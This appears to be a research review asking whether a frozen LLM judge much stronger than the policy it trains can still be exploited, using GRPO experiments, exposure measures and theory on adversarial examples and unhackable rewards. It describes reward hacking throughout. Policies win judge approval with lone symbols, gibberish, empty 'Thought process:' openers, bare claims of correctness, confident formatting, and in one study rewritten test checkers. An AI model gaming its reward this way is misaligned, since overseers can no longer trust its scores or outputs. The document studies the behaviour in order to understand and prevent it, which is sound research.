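# Can a much stronger judge be exploited by the model it trains?

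## Training against a judge, and the two claims in dispute

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, some procedure scores them, and an update makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. When the policy is a language model, the score often comes from a second language model, called the judge. The update uses no other information about quality, so when the judge gives a bad output a high score, training pushes the policy toward that output just as it would toward a good one.

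Researchers disagree about how much a better judge reduces this problem. Some expect training to find the flaws of any judge that stays fixed during the run, however capable it is. A competing view is that a judge far more capable than the policy still has flaws, but only on outputs so different from anything the policy writes that training never reaches them.

### One step of training, repeated

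Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies, with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. At each step, the policy wrote eight solutions to each of eight problems. The judge read one problem and one solution at a time, without the answer key, and was told to answer Yes or No to whether the final answer was correct. The program converted the judge's leaning toward Yes into a reward between 0 and 1. The update then made the high-scoring solutions more likely and the rest less likely. Wang ran this for 150 to 250 steps and never updated the judge, which is what "fixed" or "frozen" means in this literature.

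The update rule was GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the DeepSeekMath paper. GRPO grades on a curve. Each solution gets an "advantage", the number that decides how hard the update pushes it up or down:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the judge gives 1 to two of the eight solutions and 0 to the other six. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted solution has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If one of the two accepted solutions is wrong, its advantage is still +1.73. If the judge gives all eight the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *RePO* (2025) links this weakness to problems that are too easy or too hard. A flaw in the judge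 therefore affects training only when the judge scores the flawed output above others in its group.

The signal is also coarse. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and a founding member of OpenAI, complained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that the update applies one number to every token (word or piece of a word) in an attempt, including the mistaken steps. Training therefore makes a faulty line in an accepted solution more likely, along with the correct lines around it.

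### Why a model does the scoring

A program can check whether a number matches an answer key or code passes its tests, but not whether the code is maintainable, an essay is good, or a line of research was worth pursuing. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post for Google DeepMind's Amplified Oversight team, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that nearly every task has some "fuzzy" part that a program cannot check. People cannot judge these parts fast enough for training, since a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore expect developers to use current AI systems to score the next generation.

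*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind the post, states the same expectation. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) This is awkward for anyone who hopes to rely on a much stronger judge, because the older model would judge the newer one.

Judges come in two main types. A reward model is a network trained on comparisons, each recording which of two outputs a person or another model preferred. It returns a single number and no reasoning. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to evaluate an output, and it may reason before giving a verdict. Developers turn these verdicts into rewards in various ways. Wang used the relative probability of Yes and No, while Kenton and colleagues sampled the judge eight times and averaged the verdicts, so six favourable votes would give a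 reward of 0.75.

### When the verdict is wrong

The score the policy trains on is the proxy reward. An experimenter needs a separate measure, the gold reward, which is treated as the truth, to tell whether a rising proxy reward reflects better work. This is why so many experiments on judges use mathematics, where an answer key exists and the experimenter can keep it out of the training signal. In other areas, the gold reward may itself be a model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as the judges. Even with an answer key, the program that reads the policy's answers can misread them. Wang checked 300 solutions that the judge had accepted and the key had marked wrong, all from runs in which the policy's answer format had drifted, and found that 5.7% were errors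 by the answer-reading program.

One of Wang's examples shows a real mistake by the judge. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy had to find how many pictures three people drew in total, given that Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. It correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model about five times the policy's size, gave the solution a reward of 0.82 and accepted it.

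An exploit is an output like this one, which earns a high reward despite being bad by the gold measure. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy reward through exploits while the gold reward stalls or falls. The policy here only made an addition error in an otherwise tidy solution, so an exploit need not involve the cunning that the word "hacking" suggests.

Exploits can also be text that no person would write. Karpathy described a run in which the reward suddenly jumped to its maximum, as if the policy had learned to solve every maths problem. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that had never appeared in the judge's training and that the judge gave full marks. A more capable judge would plausibly catch the bad sum. It is less clear that greater capability also removes blind spots for gibberish, since the judge in Karpathy's run was presumably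 capable of seeing that "dhdhdhdh" is not mathematics.

A judge's false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. In the pictures example, the judge's threshold was set so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions. Before training began, it accepted 22% of the wrong solutions from the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and, by the same standard, 16% of those from the 0.5-billion-parameter policy. The rate therefore depends on the policy as well as the judge, and here the larger policy's mistakes were harder to spot.

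The second number, AUC, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the judge and policy in the pictures example, it was 0.87. Both numbers are averages over the outputs the policy produces at the time. A judge can have an excellent AUC and still give top marks to a few terrible outputs, and optimization rewards those outputs most.

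It also helps to measure how hard a policy has pressed on its judge. The simplest form of pressure is best-of-n, which involves no training: draw n outputs and keep the one the judge scores highest. A larger n gives the judge's mistakes more chances to win. To put best-of-n and reinforcement learning on one scale, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimized one. This is the average, over outputs y from the optimized policy, of

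ln (probability of y under the optimized policy ÷ probability of y under the starting policy)

and its unit is the nat. At zero nats nothing has changed. At 5 nats the optimized policy gives its own typical outputs about 150 times the probability that the starting policy gave them.

### The two claims

Claim A is that every fixed learned judge has exploits and strong optimization finds them. Claim B is that when the judge is far stronger than the policy, the exploits exist but training does not find them.

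A cautious form of Claim A goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). They argued that sophisticated rewards have to refer to abstract concepts, which a designer may have to get from a learned model such as a neural network. Neural networks can have adversarial counterexamples, which are inputs found by searching for the network's mistakes. A learned reward is also a function of very many dimensions, and a pathologically high value along just one of them may be enough to make it hackable.

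Karpathy said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that training against a large language model (LLM) judge is "almost guaranteed" to find adversarial examples for it. Developers can add nonsense such as "dhdhdhdh" to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but he said the new judge would have adversarial examples of its own. He thought repeating this would probably make them harder and harder to find, but he was not sure.

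Brown-Cohen and Kenton make the strongest version of the claim. They hypothesize that strong optimization against any fixed provider of reward, "no matter how intelligent", will find and exploit its flaws unless developers add something to the process to prevent it. They suggest debate, in which a second player attacks the policy's answer before the judge rules. In every set-up they tried, a policy trained directly on the judge's scores learned to hack the judge. This is good evidence about the judges they used, but the judge in their main experiment was a smaller and less capable model than the policy, which soon overtook it at the task. Applying the hypothesis to a judge far more capable than the policy is therefore an extrapolation.

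Claim B comes from an idea in the same 2016 paper, shortly after its warning about learned rewards. Amodei and colleagues point out that a potentially powerful agent has an advantage over a static reward function, which can't respond to attempts to game it. They suggest making the reward function an agent too, so that it could search for situations that the first agent claims are worth a high reward but that a human would rate low. They add that this second agent would have to be "more powerful (in a somewhat subtle sense)" than the agent it checks.

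They do not explain the subtle sense, and the passage supports Claim B less than a quick reading suggests. They say that greater power is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. The checker they imagine also acts and responds, whereas the judge in Claim B is frozen. A frozen judge is a static object in the sense they were worried about, however capable it is.

Paul Christiano, one of that paper's authors, worked on the problem at about the same time. He started by assuming that the overseer is smarter than the agent in training, but he did not think this was enough to solve the problem. If the agent is asked to draw an original picture, it might copy an existing one with a few changes. It needs to look at only one picture to do this, while the overseer would have to consider every existing picture to rule out copying, so even a much smarter overseer may still give full marks to a derivative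 work. Direct scoring succeeds only if the overseer is better informed than the agent about whether this particular output is good. The agent starts with an advantage, because the computation that produced the output is evidence about it.

Christiano's hope therefore rested on a smarter overseer that could also see something of how the agent reached its output. Judges in recent experiments often can't see this. In the runs by Kenton and colleagues, for instance, the judge sees the policy's answer but not its reasoning.

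So Claim B, as worded above, goes further than any of these writers did. A milder version is common. Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. This implies that the capability gap (how much stronger the judge is than the policy) matters, but not that a large enough gap brings safety. Kenton also co-wrote the "no matter how intelligent" hypothesis.

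### Existence and budget

Claims A and B are compatible. Claim A has two parts: some possible outputs are bad but rewarded by the judge, and strong optimization finds them. Whether the second part is true depends on how much optimization counts as "strong". Claim B includes the first part, but its prediction is limited to a given budget, meaning a particular policy, training method, and number of samples and steps.

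The same judge, with the same flaw, could satisfy Claim A over an astronomically long run and Claim B over a 150-step run of Wang's recipe, which draws 64 solutions per step, or 9,600 in all. If the policy produces some exploit once in a thousand outputs, the exploit will appear about ten times in the 150-step run, and whenever the judge scores it above the rest of its group, the update will make it more common. If the policy produces it once in a billion outputs, the chance that it appears at all is about 1 in 100,000. These figures assume the odds stay constant. In a real run they change as the policy changes, and half-successful versions of an exploit can make the full exploit more likely.

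Karpathy made both points in one answer. He called the exploits almost guaranteed, but said that 10 or 20 steps against a judge might work and that 100 or 1,000 would not. Those figures are a practitioner's rule of thumb. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* makes the same point in terms of KL divergence, saying that reward hacking can arise beyond a certain KL budget.

The claims contradict each other only if "strong optimization" means the amount developers use, or if Claim B is meant to hold for training of any length. It is still an open question whether a stronger judge makes even the easiest exploit take more training to find than developers use. The judge in Wang's pictures example was nowhere near that strong. It accepted more than one in five of the policy's wrong answers before the first update, so no search for an exploit was needed.

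## Three things "unexploitable" can mean: no exploit exists, none is sampled, none is reinforced

Calling a judge unexploitable can mean three things. The strongest is that no exploit exists, meaning the judge rewards no bad string that the policy could write. A weaker meaning is that exploits exist but the policy almost never samples one. The weakest is that the policy sometimes samples exploits, but too rarely, or with too small an advantage, for the update to make them common.

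Whether an exploit exists depends only on the judge. Whether the policy samples an exploit, and whether the update reinforces it, also depends on the policy, the prompts, the update rule and the length of the run, so the same frozen judge can be safe with one policy and unsafe with another.

Claim B is that training does not find a far stronger judge's exploits. This requires only that the policy does not sample them or that training does not reinforce them. In either case, the judge is effectively unexploitable for that policy, training method and budget.

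### Counting rewarded exploits

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn the two weaker properties into something measurable. Take one recognizable kind of bad output, such as an answer that consists of a lone "{". Training can reinforce this pattern only when the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. If the policy writes N responses per step, the expected number of rewarded exploits per step is

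exposure = N × p × FPR

Here p is the share of the policy's responses that follow the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate on that pattern alone.

Suppose N is 256. If 1.2% of responses follow the pattern and the judge accepts 61% of them, exposure is 256 × 0.012 × 0.61, or about 1.9 rewarded exploits a step. A 300-step run would contain more than 500 rewarded exploits even if p never grew. Now suppose the judge accepts the pattern about as often, 60% of the time, but the policy writes it only once in a million responses. A rewarded exploit then occurs about once every 6,500 steps, and a 300-step run has less than a 5% chance of containing one.

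A stronger judge directly reduces only FPR. Cutting FPR from 60% to 6% divides exposure by ten, whereas p fell by a factor of 12,000 between the two examples. Much of Claim B therefore depends on p, and on the hope that the policy will rarely hit the flaws that remain in a strong judge.

A low p gives less protection in a larger run. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, drew eight responses to each of 1,024 prompts per step, or 8,192 in all. At that size, the one-in-a-million pattern would earn a reward about every 200 steps. One reward is far from enough to make the pattern dominant. More sampling makes discovery more likely, but it doesn't strengthen the pull on the policy in proportion, because each update averages over more responses. Still, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 coding runs and found that more attempts per prompt can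 make reward hacking dominant earlier.

### When p does not stay low

A rise in p during the run matters more than batch size. Suppose p starts at one in a million and doubles every 20 steps, perhaps because milder versions of the pattern also earn reward. By step 300, p is above 3%, and the 256-response run rewards about five exploits per step.

Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, came across what may be a real case. A policy with 4 billion parameters was learning to answer factual questions, and GPT-4o judged its answers against a reference. After about 400 uneventful steps, the judge's acceptance rate on a separate set of questions rose from about 5% to about 95% over a few hundred steps. The policy had started writing longer answers with headers, bullet points and sections titled "Key context". At the end of training, on a fixed sample of 150 questions, the judge accepted 31.3%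 of the answers, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer.

The judge had this weakness before training began. When GPT-4o reformatted the untrained model's answers, under instructions not to change the content, the share it accepted as a judge rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Su did not track how often the policy used the style at each step, so the link to a rising p is an inference. The takeover also happened in only one of 16 runs, and Su has not seen another since switching to a shorter judging prompt. Still, it happened even though the judge was presumably far more capable than the policy, had the correct answer, and had seen a low hacking rate for the first 400 steps.

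Training before the reinforcement learning stage can raise p too. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that tests the solution in another, and let them rewrite both. The checker, a program rather than a learned judge, passed every successful rewrite, so its FPR was in effect 100%. Even so, six of eight off-the-shelf models never started cheating this way during reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the resistant models (trained them further on example solutions) on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which cheated. In the next round of reinforcement learning, several of them began to cheat within 100 steps, and two reached peak cheating rates of 80 to 90%. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, stayed near zero, but for the others the loophole had been effectively unexploitable only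 until a small change in the policy.

Showing that p is low is also hard. If a pattern is absent from 4,000 responses, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 1 in 1,300. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about 3 million responses with no instance of the pattern. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes a shortcut that steers the policy toward exploits and then corrects the estimate for the steering, but early in training its estimates were too low by orders of magnitude.

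### Planting exploits to see which one wins

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure, measured before training, predicts which flaw a policy will exploit. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, has 1.5 billion parameters and worked on math problems with whole-number answers. Seven judges, most of them small, supplied the reward. Each judge could see the reference answer, so it only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched, which is easier than checking a solution without a reference.

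The study used 14 patterns. Thirteen came from Huang and colleagues and included lone symbols, gibberish, and bare assertions that the answer is correct. The last, an opening phrase such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it, came from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). That paper reports that answers containing only punctuation fooled GPT-4o up to 35% of the time.

Lyu and colleagues found only 19 instances of these patterns in 174,760 responses from the unmodified policy. Even if a judge had accepted every one, their combined exposure would have started below 0.03 per step. So they planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by exploits. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these doses across three versions of the policy so that every pattern appeared once at each dose. This separated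 p from FPR, which might otherwise rise and fall together. They then measured p for each version, multiplied it by each judge's FPR, and recorded the result before training began.

The 36 main runs each lasted 300 steps of 256 responses, and 33 of them used planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited when wrong outputs that followed it and still won the judge's approval rose by at least five percentage points as a share of test outputs, and stayed up at the next test. This happened in 12 runs, and in each of them the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure.

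| Score computed before training | Runs in which it picked the first exploit (of 12) | AUC for exploited against unexploited patterns (24 core runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| FPR alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| p alone | 2 | 0.847 |

By AUC, FPR alone predicts nearly as well as exposure, so a list of the judge's flaws is already informative. But FPR is often wrong about which of several serious flaws the policy will reach first. In five of the 12 runs, the winning pattern had neither the highest FPR nor the highest p.

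Exposure also predicted when exploitation set in, which was roughly at step 280 divided by exposure, or about step 145 for the pattern with an exposure of 1.9 per step. Each exploited pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before that point. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited in the main runs, but those runs were limited to 300 steps, and a longer run might well lower the threshold.

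Planted exploits made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in these runs, far more contamination than a developer would expect by accident. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted that one pattern would win and either p or FPR alone predicted the other. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs.

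In four runs, a rule rejected one pattern outright, as a developer might patch a flaw after discovering it. The model still exploited the judge in all four. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern that had originally taken over, and a different pattern took over only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had.

### Why exploitation happened only on hard prompts

Lyu and colleagues sorted problems into a hard set, which the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, and an easy set, which it solved five to seven times. They ran twelve pairs of runs, and the two runs in each pair differed only in which set they used. The policy exploited the judge on the hard set in seven pairs and on the easy set in none. Some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4 on easy problems but did not develop into exploitation.

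The judges were no stricter on easy problems, where they accepted the same share of planted exploits, 14.7%. The difference comes from grading on a curve. In a group of eight responses of which the judge accepts a share q, each accepted response has the advantage

√(7(1 − q) ÷ 8q)

This is the group-relative advantage from the first section, except that the standard deviation divides by seven instead of eight. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about 20% of responses on hard problems and about 64% on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore has an advantage of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. The advantage is larger on hard problems because an exploit may be the only accepted response in its group, while on easy problems correct solutions earn the same reward.

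Rejected attempts count as well. Averaged over accepted and rejected attempts, a pattern's advantage is proportional to

(FPR − q) ÷ √(q(1 − q))

This is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than it accepts the policy's typical response. With q at 64%, a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time is penalized on average, and training slowly removes it. Training likewise discourages an exploit that the judge accepts 5% of the time when it accepts the policy's ordinary answers 50% of the time. This supports Claim B because it gives a lasting reason for an exploit to go unreinforced, beyond the run being short.

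The protection disappears on problems that the policy cannot solve. There q is close to zero, so even a pattern with a low FPR has a positive average advantage, and a lone accepted response in a group of eight gets an advantage of about 2.5. Coding runs by Deng and colleagues are consistent with this, since hacking tended to start earlier when easy problems came first than under many other orderings. They suggest that this ordering leaves the hard problems together at the end, with few correct solutions to compete against a hack. The evidence from Lyu and colleagues is confounded, though, because their hard and easy problems also came from different sources.

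### A more accurate judge that was easier to exploit

Huang and colleagues had earlier tried to improve a small judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 of its own assessments that agreed with GPT-4o's. They called the result R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B. On a fixed set of difficult answers, the share of correct answers that the judge recognized rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of the answers it accepted that were correct rose from 68% to 73%.

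They then used each judge to train a policy with 7 billion parameters. A rule-based program checked every answer first, and the judge assessed only the answers the program rejected. With the fine-tuned judge, the training reward rose sharply after about 450 steps, while the policy's performance, as assessed by GPT-4o, eventually fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. This did not happen with the original judge, which was less accurate.

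The original judge was not robust. When Huang and colleagues tested it directly, it accepted lone symbols 23.6% of the time and gibberish 20.8%. They suspected their policy was too weak to exploit it.

Exposure is another possible explanation. Lyu and colleagues ran both judges with the same three starting policies, so for each policy p was identical and only FPR differed. The fine-tuned judge was again more accurate. Its balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on correct and on wrong responses) was 0.979 on the policy's own responses, against 0.933 for the original. But it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, against 13% for the original, and "Thought process:" on 61%, against 37%. On hard problems, all three policies exploited the fine-tuned judge and only one exploited the original. That policy was also the only one whose leading pattern had an exposure above 1.92 with the original judge.

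Three runs per judge is a small sample, but the judges came in the same order in both studies. Accuracy and robustness to odd inputs are different kinds of strength. An accuracy score barely measures how a judge handles answers like "{", because they hardly ever appear in the set used to compute it. Across the four core judges, ranking the less accurate ones as riskier did worse than guessing.

A judge's size didn't predict whether it was exploited either. The smallest judge in the study, xVerify-0.5B-I, has half a billion parameters and was built specifically to verify answers. It accepted each planted string on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Huang and colleagues trained a policy against a 3-billion-parameter version for about 550 steps and also saw no reward hacking.

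### A large judge with one hole

The largest judge that Lyu and colleagues trained against was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, which has 35 billion parameters compared with the policy's 1.5 billion. It rarely accepted 13 of the 14 patterns, and the highest rate among them was 3.2% of problems, for "Thought process:". But it accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems, even though the judging prompt told it to reject nonsensical answers.

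Whether this hole mattered depended on the policy. When "{" made up 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples, Lyu and colleagues predicted no exploitation, and none occurred. They report the other two runs only as part of a group. In those runs "{" made up 1.2% and 4.0% of the examples, which would put its exposure at about 2.6 and 8.7. Both values are above the 1.92 cut-off, which correctly predicted the outcome of every run with this judge, so both policies almost certainly exploited the hole. A judge more than 20 times the policy's size was therefore safe against one version of that policy and probably unsafe against two others that differed only in their fine-tuning examples.

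A second large model, Qwen3.8-27B, looked much harder to fool. It accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other planted strings. Even at the highest rate at which any policy wrote these two patterns, exposure stayed below 0.17 per step, so Lyu and colleagues did not train a policy against this judge. This is roughly what Claim B predicts: flaws exist but earn too few rewards to matter. However, the evidence is limited to the judge's response to 14 known strings, and no training run confirmed it. Huang and colleagues found a similar contrast between two older judges of equal size. Their attacks fooled the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B 1.2% of the time on average, and its mathematics-specialized version 12.0% of the time.

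### What exposure leaves out

Exposure can be computed only for patterns that someone has listed. Every policy in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable one might write exploits outside the 14 families. The patterns were also planted, so the runs show what happens once a policy writes an exploit often enough, but not how it comes to write one. The three control runs had no planted patterns, and none showed exploitation within 300 steps, even though their judge was the most vulnerable of the seven. This supports Claim B for this policy and budget.

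A measurement taken at the start also doesn't predict what follows the first exploit. In one of the runs with two planted patterns, use of an empty claim of authority (that "my advanced algorithms" had found the answer correct) rose sharply at step 50. The second pattern, asserting that the answer was correct and provable, had a starting exposure of only 0.89, well under the cut-off. Its use rose sharply 20 steps later, and it had replaced the first pattern by the end of the run.

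Once the first exploit fills most of a group, the group's average acceptance approaches the judge's FPR for that exploit, here 61%. The judge accepted the second exploit on 90% of problems, so responses that used it scored above the group average whenever the policy still sampled them. Lyu and colleagues saw such later exploits in six runs, and the later exploit had the higher FPR each time. The policy starts with the exploit it reaches first, then moves to one that the judge accepts more reliably, if it still samples that one.

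## The argument that every fixed learned judge can be fooled

Unlike a calculation of exposure, the general argument for Claim A needs no list of exploits, because it doesn't depend on what they are. It has four premises:

1. A learned judge makes mistakes on some inputs.
2. In some of these mistakes, the judge scores a bad output above honest work.
3. Optimization moves the policy toward whatever scores highest.
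4. The judge does not change in response.

The last premise is true of a frozen judge by definition. Developers can instead keep updating the judge, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) does by training it against a generator, but Claim A is not about judges of that kind. The other three premises need evidence.

### Why fooling inputs are unavoidable for many classifiers

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In 2018, two groups proved that for broad classes of problems, no classifier can avoid adversarial examples. Both proofs use concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any region that fills half of the space.

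If paint covers the northern hemisphere of a globe and extends 0.1 radians past the equator, about 6 degrees of latitude, it covers 55% of the surface. On a sphere in 1,001 dimensions, a hemisphere extended by the same angle covers at least 99.6%, because almost all of the surface lies near the equator. The hemisphere grows least of all regions that cover half the sphere, a result known as an isoperimetric inequality. Any other region that covers half the sphere, however jagged or scattered, therefore also covers at least 99.6% when extended by 0.1 radians.

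Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, apply this to classifiers. Take a label that the classifier gives to at most half of the sphere. The other labels fill at least half, so almost every point is a short step from one of them. For a random example of the class, the chance that the classifier already mislabels it, or that a step of length ε changes its label, is at least

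1 − V × √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε² ÷ 2)

Here n is the number of dimensions and V is the class's peak density relative to an even spread over the whole sphere. A class that fills half of the sphere evenly has V = 2, so with 1,001 dimensions and a step of 0.1, the chance is at least 99%. If V is 240, the formula gives a number below zero, so it provides no guarantee.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses a more realistic model of data, which assumes that a smooth function turns d random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve, into an image. "Smooth" means that moving the random numbers by a distance r moves the image by at most L × r. For any classifier that gives no single label to more than half of the images, more than 80% of images lie within 2L of an image that it labels differently. If L = 1, d = 10,000, and a typical image is the same size as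 a typical list of random numbers (about 100), then 2L is about 2% of the image's size.

They also prove that accurate classifiers share weaknesses. If two classifiers disagree on at most 5% of images, then for more than 70% of images a single change of that size flips both labels. If this carried over to judges, a second judge would add less protection than one might hope.

### What the theorems leave open for text

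The theorems hold for every classifier, including a perfect one, so they show that a nearby input gets a different label but not that the label is wrong. Fawzi and colleagues accept the consequence that either small changes can fool people too, or natural images do not come from a smooth, high-dimensional generator. With text, a small change often should alter the verdict. In Wang's pictures problem, changing the final answer from 31 to 41 makes a wrong answer correct, so a perfect judge would have to change its verdict.

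Text is also much more concentrated than the theorems allow. Shafahi and colleagues have a version for an attacker who may change at most ε of n coordinates, which guarantees success with probability at least

1 − 2U × exp(−ε² ÷ n)

where U is again the peak density. To apply this to text, treat each token as a coordinate and suppose that 10 of 50,000 possible tokens are plausible at each position. U is then 5,000 multiplied by itself n times. The exponential offsets at most a factor of 2.7 per token, even if the attacker may change every token. So the bound is below zero at any length, and this theorem gives no guarantee about text.

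Shafahi and colleagues list concentrated data as one way to escape their bounds, and they call the question in their title ill-posed. In their experiments, classifiers of colour photographs were much easier to attack than classifiers of enlarged handwritten digits, although both kinds of image had just over 3,000 dimensions. They attribute the difference to how widely the photographs are spread. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration of measure from samples of real datasets and concluded that it is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. Some of the weakness therefore comes from the classifiers, and better ones could remove that part.

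The theorems also matter less for a strict judge. The simple bounds apply to the label that covers the smaller share of inputs. If a judge accepts few outputs, that label is "accept", and the bounds guarantee that accepted outputs are close to rejected ones. The risk in training is the reverse, that a bad output is close to an accepted one. The general formula in Fawzi and colleagues covers this case. For a judge that accepts one output in a million, a change of 2L is guaranteed to reach an accepted output from only about 0.3% of starting points, and guaranteeing it for half of them requires a change of 4.75L. The accepted output may also be a good one.

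Theorems that hold for any classifier still apply to a judge that reasons before its verdict, because its average score is still a fixed function of the text. Letting the judge answer "don't know" does offer a way to avoid them. Shafahi and colleagues note that a classifier with this option can leave most of the input space unlabelled, though attackers can then push good inputs into the "don't know" region. That is a serious problem for a classifier that has to read road signs, but a judge can give a zero to any text it can't follow, so a policy gains nothing by writing such text.

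Measurement gives better evidence that judges err. Lyu and colleagues tested two large judges, and even the more robust one sometimes accepted an empty opening phrase. A single wrong acceptance proves that an exploit exists. Because the policy can write any text, Claim A does not require exploits to resemble good answers.

### When a proxy reward cannot be hacked

A judge's mistake matters to training if it leads the judge to score a worse policy above a better one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that an imperfect reward almost always does this for some pair of policies. They call a proxy reward unhackable if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. If policies may act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same score.

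One of their examples shows why randomness matters. A cleaning robot's true reward is 1 for each of three rooms it cleans, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable, because a set of rooms with a higher true reward never gets a lower proxy score.

Once the robot can act randomly, the proxy can rank a worse policy higher. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times in ten earns 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the true reward.

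Skalse and colleagues find the same problem in any set of policies with "volume", meaning that the set contains some policy along with every small adjustment to it. Considering only policies that score close to the proxy's maximum doesn't help, because this set has volume too. A useful unhackable proxy does exist for finite sets of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem about finite sets by adding a technical condition. It also extends the impossibility result to learned models of an environment, where it finds no matching exception for finite sets.

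Strictly, the theorem may not cover language models. A model has billions of weights but could write a far larger number of texts, so the policies it can express have no volume in the space of all policies. Skalse and colleagues give one infinite set without volume that allows an unhackable proxy and another where their candidate proxy fails, so the theorem doesn't settle the question for language models.

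More importantly, the theorem doesn't measure how often a judge errs. It classes a judge that errs once in a trillion outputs as hackable, along with one that errs half the time, so it can't settle whether stronger judges are safer. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition even counts harmless disagreements between the proxy and true rewards. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes might in principle solve climate change, which would earn a low proxy reward and a high true one, but training would almost certainly never find that behaviour. They suggest weighting each disagreement by the chance that optimization encounters it, which is close to exposure.

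*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition of hackability, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes. A proxy counts as hackable only if it correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour and the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the starting policy. A few scattered mistakes in the proxy are therefore not enough on their own to make it hackable.

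### Where optimization would end up

The third premise of Claim A is clearest in the ideal case, where training finds the best possible policy for a given judge. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that a policy that maximizes reward alone puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or divides it among outputs that tie. If some exploit outscores every honest answer, the ideal policy writes only exploits, however rare they were at the start of training.

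If the score has a maximum, as it does when the judge returns a probability of Yes, an exploit cannot outscore an honest answer that already receives the maximum. It can still outscore the policy's honest attempts on problems where those attempts score badly.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Training then maximizes

average reward − c × KL divergence

where c sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, treat the probability p(y) of each output y as a variable and require the probabilities to sum to 1. Write p₀(y) for the starting probability. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(y) is zero:

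reward(y) − c × [ln(p(y) ÷ p₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

The constant λ enforces the sum and is the same for every output. Solving for p(y) gives

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(reward(y) ÷ c) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same short derivation. Korbak and colleagues read the result as Bayesian updating, in which the starting policy is the prior belief and the reward is the evidence.

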